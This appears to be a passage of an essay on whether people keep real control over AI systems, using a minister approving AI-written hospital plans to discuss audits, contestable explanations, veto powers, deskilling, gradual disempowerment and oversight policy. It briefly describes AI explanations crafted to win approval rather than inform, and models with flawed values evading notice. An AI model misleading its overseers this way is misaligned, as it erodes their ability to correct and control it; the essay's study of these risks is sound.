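This is a much tougher test than a STOC video, and it would catch approvers who had stopped paying attention. But it seems too strict to call every approval without understanding meaningless, since a mathematician can sensibly accept a computer-checked proof she hasn't read. An audit also doesn't show that a decision is right, because people can thoroughly understand an experiment and still share its mistaken assumption. Audits are most useful where nobody has a better check. If a health ministry adopted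 them and no human could follow the hospital plan, the ministry would fail every audit and would have to use a simpler system.

### Saying what would have changed the decision

In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Jérémie Lumbroso (2026) asks for less than full understanding. He distinguishes language that gets people to do something from language that helps them understand, and worries about explanations that sound informative but serve only to win approval. For example, an AI that writes code might report that it settled a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. A supervisor can't tell from that sentence alone whether the AI had a good reason.

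His remedy is that every important choice should come with a condition that would have reversed it, stated so that someone else can test it. The programmer could add that it kept the newer version because the older one still used a feature that the team had removed. Anyone could then look in the older file, and if the feature isn't there, the stated reason is false.

Lumbroso calls a reason legible if others can read it, contestable if it also specifies what would overturn it, and verifiable if they can compare it with what the system does. He once had AI systems build a mobile app in a programming language he didn't know. He could verify that the app did what he wanted, but he could only read and challenge their reasons for building it the way they did. He offers this as an illustration rather than proof that his method works.

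He would score a record by whether a second reader can use it to predict what the system would do if the inputs changed. Suppose the explanation in the hospital plan is that a ward closes because the next one is a 35-minute drive away, and would have stayed open if the drive took more than 45 minutes. An auditor can change the drive to 50 minutes, run the system again and see whether the ward stays open. If it still closes, the stated reason was false or incomplete. Pamuk objected that people have to take such explanations on trust, but with this test they would have to trust only the auditor.

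The test is less useful when a choice depends on hundreds of things at once. With a longer drive, the ward might stay open only if midwives' pay remained low and two other wards closed, and a full list of such conditions would be as hard to follow as the plan. A choice can also pass the test and still be terrible. If the record says that the system would have kept the ward open had the district voted for the government, the auditor may well confirm this. But the minister, the courts and the voters could then all judge what she found.

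### Sorting the hospital plan

The minister can use these methods on some parts of the plan but not on others.

| Part of the plan | How people could check it | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Spending stays within the budget | Add it up | Whether the money will buy what the plan assumes |
| Nobody lives more than an hour from a maternity ward | Compare a list of routes with a map | Whether an hour is short enough |
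| No other plan meets the stated aims better | Check a mathematical proof, if one exists | Whether the aims and estimates are right |
| The forecasts of beds and ambulance times are accurate | Compare them with what happens over the next few weeks | How the system will do in an unusual year |
| A ward closes for the reason given | Change the relevant fact and run the system again | Whether it is a good reason |
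| The new units will reduce stroke deaths over ten years | Wait, and compare towns that got units at different times | What another plan would have achieved |
| Better stroke care is worth longer drives to maternity wards | No check exists | Whether people would accept the trade-off if they understood it |

Nobody can check the last item, the trade-off, the way they can check a map, because people disagree about values. Zhang and colleagues limit their method to claims that are definitely true or false. Two AI systems could debate the trade-off, and this might help the minister decide, but a researcher couldn't mark her decision right or wrong. A method that works on factual questions may therefore not lead her to better trade-offs.

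Some facts also can't be checked, because nobody will ever observe the same hospitals under two different plans. The debate experiments all used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, so the results can't show how often judges are wrong when nobody knows the answer.

Results that take years to appear can come too late to be useful. If the new stroke units take ten years to show their full effect, the supplier may have replaced the system several times by then. The ministry could learn sooner by choosing at random which towns get their units first, then comparing them with the towns still waiting. This would test the stroke units but not the whole plan, and some patients would have to wait longer for the sake of the comparison.

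The system may also affect the evidence that people use to check it. Suppose the plan closes a town's stroke clinic because the system forecasts little demand. Some people with mild strokes then stay at home, so doctors record fewer cases. The forecast would appear accurate to auditors who looked only at hospital data, and next year's system, trained on the new records, would forecast even less demand. To find the mistake, auditors would need figures that don't depend on who reaches a clinic, such as a regular survey of residents begun before the clinic closed.

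## Whether the power to refuse keeps authority real

The health minister can't check every part of the hospital plan, but she can still refuse to sign it, end the supplier's contract or have the system switched off. Arguably, people who can't judge individual decisions still rule as long as they can remove whoever makes them. Most voters control their governments in roughly this way.

Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that the right to dismiss can be valuable even to a minister who can never evaluate a plan, as long as bad results eventually show and somebody else can do the work. It is less clear that she could still use that right after signing every plan for twenty years.

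### The monarch's veto

A bill that the British Parliament has passed becomes law only with the monarch's assent. According to the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders and guide to the Proceedings*, the last monarch to refuse was Queen Anne, who rejected a bill about the Scottish militia in 1708. Even she was following the advice of her ministers, who opposed the bill because a French invasion fleet was heading for Scotland.

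The journalist Walter Bagehot explained in *The English Constitution* (1867) how a country could keep a queen while other people governed it. He distinguished the dignified parts of the constitution, such as the Queen, which win people's loyalty, from the efficient parts, such as the cabinet, which do the governing. He compared an old constitution to an old man who still wears the fashions of his youth and looks the same, although everything people can't see has changed.

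Bagehot thought the monarch had the right to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. She had no veto, and would have to "sign her own death-warrant" if both Houses of Parliament sent it to her. Her rights could still give her influence, since a monarch who had reigned for decades would remember things her ministers had never known. Times Higher Education's *Speaking Volumes* reports that the future George V copied out Bagehot's three rights in 1894.

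In 1913, opponents of self-government for Ireland urged George V to refuse assent to the Home Rule Bill. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, told him that no monarch had defied ministers in this way for two centuries, and that doing so would drag the Crown into party politics. The king still considered refusing, but only to avert a national disaster. He warned his ministers and invited the parties to a conference at Buckingham Palace, which failed. He signed the bill in September 1914.

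Once every monarch signs every bill, ministers stop preparing for a refusal, and the public comes to see refusing as an abuse of the office. The veto therefore becomes harder to use, even though nobody has abolished it.

The same could happen to the minister. Suppose stopping a bad plan would prevent 20 units of harm, and refusing any plan causes 5 units while her officials keep an alternative ready. She should then refuse whenever she thinks the chance that the plan is bad is above 25%. If the officials stop preparing alternatives and the harm from refusing rises to 15, she needs to be more than 75% sure. If it rises to 25, she should sign even a plan she knows is bad.

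Other people may also bypass a refusal. In 1990, King Baudouin of Belgium refused on grounds of conscience to sign a law permitting abortion. The government declared him unable to reign, the ministers enacted the law themselves, and parliament restored him to the throne within two days. If a minister refused to sign, the cabinet might likewise have a replacement ready by that evening.

### What the office is still for

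A monarch without a usable veto still helps the government continue when a prime minister resigns, because everyone knows who appoints the next one. The office can also matter in an emergency. In April 1940, German invaders demanded that King Haakon VII of Norway appoint the fascist Vidkun Quisling as prime minister. Haakon told his cabinet that he would abdicate rather than do so, and the cabinet supported him.

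Haakon didn't need expertise to see what was wrong with a government that an invading army had chosen. Similarly, the minister could know nothing about budgets and still refuse to sign if she learned that hackers had altered the system. But a reserve power like this protects people only from disasters that are easy to recognise.

The monarchy's history is in one way more reassuring than the minister's situation, because the monarch's power passed to other people, whom voters could increasingly question and replace. Few people in Britain regret that the king can't block their laws. If the minister's power passed to an AI system, voters would have nobody new to hold to account, except perhaps the system's supplier.

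Monarchs lost power partly through habit, but also under pressure from Parliament, which had executed one king and driven out another within the previous century, and which controlled taxation. So the British case is good evidence that a power can be lost through disuse, but weaker evidence that this will happen without such pressure.

### The kind master

Bagehot's queen could rely on her ministers to treat her well. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that relying on someone's goodwill is itself a loss of freedom. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he argues that one agent dominates another when it has the power to interfere in the other's choices and the other doesn't control that power. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders tomorrow.

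One person can also interfere with another without dominating them. In one of Pettit's examples, you want to drink less, so you give me the key to your alcohol cupboard and tell me to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If you ask for a drink tonight and I refuse, I am interfering with you, but on terms you set.

By this standard, even excellent hospital plans could leave patients dominated if they and their representatives don't control whoever makes the plans. If the system is only a tool, its supplier or the ministry dominates them. Critics of Pettit reply that interference hardly makes anyone less free if it is very unlikely. That objection is reasonable if the master is dependably kind, but a supplier can change its model's behaviour with an update.

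Pettit thinks citizens must share equally in controlling their government, and that their control must be effective and must not depend on anyone else's willingness to go along with it. An off switch fails the last condition if it works only while the supplier chooses to respect it. George V's veto also failed that condition, since it would have worked only if his ministers had accepted it.

He also distinguishes control from influence. Someone who grabs a bus's steering wheel at random influences where the bus goes but doesn't control it, because control means steering it toward a destination. If the minister can't tell good plans from bad ones and refuses one in five to show who is in charge, she likewise influences the outcome without controlling it. She has more control if she refuses every plan that breaks a promise to voters and the next plan she receives keeps that promise.

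### Whether people lose the skill to take over

Switching the system off is a real option only if somebody can do its work. The World Economic Forum article on oversight describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and may become less able to notice what a contract has left out.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using an AI detection system in late 2021. The centres used the system only on some days, so the same 19 doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of the patients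 they examined without it in the three months after. The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been practising for almost 28 years on average.

This is a large drop for such experienced doctors, but the study wasn't a randomised trial. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, though the drop remained after statistical adjustment. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that seasonal changes could also have contributed. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the growths they missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones.

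Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted how often each found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide. The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and in 27.2% after it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, although the results for the experienced group are compatible with a fall to about 23%.

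Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may wear off after doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on the system, since it hadn't raised their detection rate while they were using it.

A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI did not decline. In a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection* (2026), Henry and East object that doctors in that study found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without AI and only 0.7% with it. They suspect that the system distracts doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team answers in *Reply to Henry and East* that these percentages represent only 31 and 16 cancers, averaging about two centimetres across. Doctors wouldn't normally need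 AI to spot cancers that large, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some other way.

Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore plausible but unproven. In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise one part of a job less and pay more attention to others. They think this becomes unsafe only when a hospital doesn't preserve the skills it would need if the AI failed or misled people. They recommend measuring doctors' performance with and without AI, and scheduling regular work with it switched off. Budzyń and two co-authors say in a published reply that their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter.

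A ministry could lose its skills faster than these doctors did, because the doctors all kept doing colonoscopies. Once the system writes every hospital plan, the analysts who used to write them will find other jobs, and nobody will train new ones. To prevent this, the minister could have her officials plan 12 of the 120 hospitals without the system each year, so each hospital's turn came once a decade. Some patients might get a worse plan that year, but the ministry would know it could still do the work.

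### Gradual disempowerment

Even a minister who wanted to keep her analysts might find it hard to justify the expense. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies through pressures like this, even if no AI system tries to seize it.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that governments, economies and cultures now serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. If AI can do the work more cheaply, companies and governments that still rely on people will fall behind those that don't. A state that gets most of its money by taxing AI profits will then have little reason to make sure its citizens are represented.

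That state could also use AI to influence what its citizens believe, which would make it harder for them to organise against it. Losses in one area would make losses in others more likely, until people could no longer reverse them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend isn't enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

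David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, summarized its central claim in an interview with Rob Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He expects politicians to end up relaying AI advice, which may make them better at their jobs at first. He also expects voters to elect candidates who promise to keep humans in charge, and competition to stop those candidates from keeping the promise. People might end up as the "useless head of state" of a machine economy they own but don't understand. He admits he has no conclusive argument that the owners would lose their share of the wealth.

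Duvenaud's picture is close to Bagehot's constitution, with machines as the efficient part. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions could get there. They bypass human judgment because they see it as an expensive bottleneck, people lose the expertise and standing to object, and bypassing them then looks even more sensible. At the end, people still have their votes and formal authority.

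People delegate all the time without any of this happening. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. A country whose ministry had forgotten how to plan hospitals wouldn't meet this definition if it could train new analysts in five years.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual accounts like this one bring in social institutions without explaining well enough how they work. The claim that being needed helps people does require more explanation. Slave owners needed their slaves' labour and treated them terribly, so being needed helps people only if they can stop working. Many democracies treat pensioners well, which suggests that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But most pensioners have working relatives, and no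 country has yet tried to protect a whole population by votes alone.

### Whether loyal advisers would help

The main reply is that people would see the danger coming. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, if researchers have solved how to make AI do what people want, political leaders and the heads of AI companies can ask truthful assistants where things are heading. There are only a few dozen of these people, they have strong reason to keep their power, and their assistants can help them reach an agreement. The essay's rough guess is that all humans losing power despite well-behaved AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from badly behaved AI.

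The essay also suggests that people could deal with a slow-moving problem as it emerged. It adds that handing decisions to trustworthy AI might be good, for the same reason that nobody would want a ten-year-old to make a country's big decisions.

This is a good reply to the claim that nobody would notice. It is weaker where people notice but would lose out by acting alone. Two companies may both know they would be better off if both kept human managers, while each fears the other will save money by dismissing its own. The essay itself imagines a future in which most people choose assistants that play down the danger because they would rather not hear about it.

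A health ministry faces less competitive pressure than a company or an army, since no rival will take its patients if its plans are a little worse. If the minister's adviser warned her that she was losing the ability to refuse, she could probably act on the warning. But she would still have to persuade the finance ministry every year to pay for analysts whose plans were no better than the system's.

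The reply is also less reassuring for patients than for leaders. If a few dozen people kept control of AI and everyone else lost influence, humans would still be in charge, but people would no longer have the equal say Christiano describes, and most patients would at best be living under a kind master.

### Making the system ask

In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposes that AI systems enforce human control themselves. A system would have to ask a person for approval before any consequential action, such as firing someone or making a large payment. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "OK", so the system might have to teach them the background and even quiz them.

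Schulman calls the idea preliminary and deeply flawed. There would be strong pressure to drop it because it would slow everything down. If each lesson took 20 minutes, one person could approve 24 actions in an eight-hour day, and a system that took 1,000 consequential actions a day would need about 42 people. He is more worried that regulators would use the requirement to protect jobs that AI should be doing. His example is the New York subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

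People could start using the power to refuse now. An assistant that asks before it spends its user's money or shares a password would also protect the user from fraud. Practice on such simple cases might keep approvers in the habit of refusing.

For the hospital plan, the system would both teach the minister the plan and test the minister on it. The minister could get full marks by learning the system's case for closing a ward, including its mistakes. As with a comprehension audit, someone else would have to ask the questions, and nobody could do that if no human could follow the plan.

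### For now, or always

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models defends human control as a precaution, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. For this phase of AI development, it generally puts Claude's duty not to undermine human oversight ahead of Claude's other aims when they conflict. Those aims include its other ethical commitments, because a model with flawed values might be confident that its ethics were right.

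Whether the power to stop a model is worth keeping depends on how often people notice harmful models in time. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model's values would lead it to do 100 units of harm, and that keeping the power to stop it causes 1 unit of harm, because people will sometimes stop a good model by mistake. If people always notice a harmful model in time, the power prevents 5 units of harm on average, well above the 1 it causes. If they notice only one harmful model in ten, it prevents 0.5 units and does more harm than good. Anthropic's reason for oversight is therefore also a reason to keep people able to notice harmful models.

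The insurance reason is also temporary, because the insurance would no longer be needed if researchers could one day verify that a model's values were good. Pettit's reason would remain, because a master with verified good values is still a master.

In a statement on 30 November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI may soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" that covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

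Burnham's warning is a good reason to act soon, since people may be unable to recover control once they lose it. But it doesn't explain why they should keep control of AI that has proved trustworthy. To justify "always", he would need something like Pettit's or Christiano's view that people are entitled to run their own affairs even if a machine would run them better.

An international agreement can give people the right to refuse, as George V had, but the right alone doesn't ensure that they can use it. The compact's independent checks might therefore be its most useful part, if inspectors asked each government to show that it could run its hospitals for a month with the system switched off.
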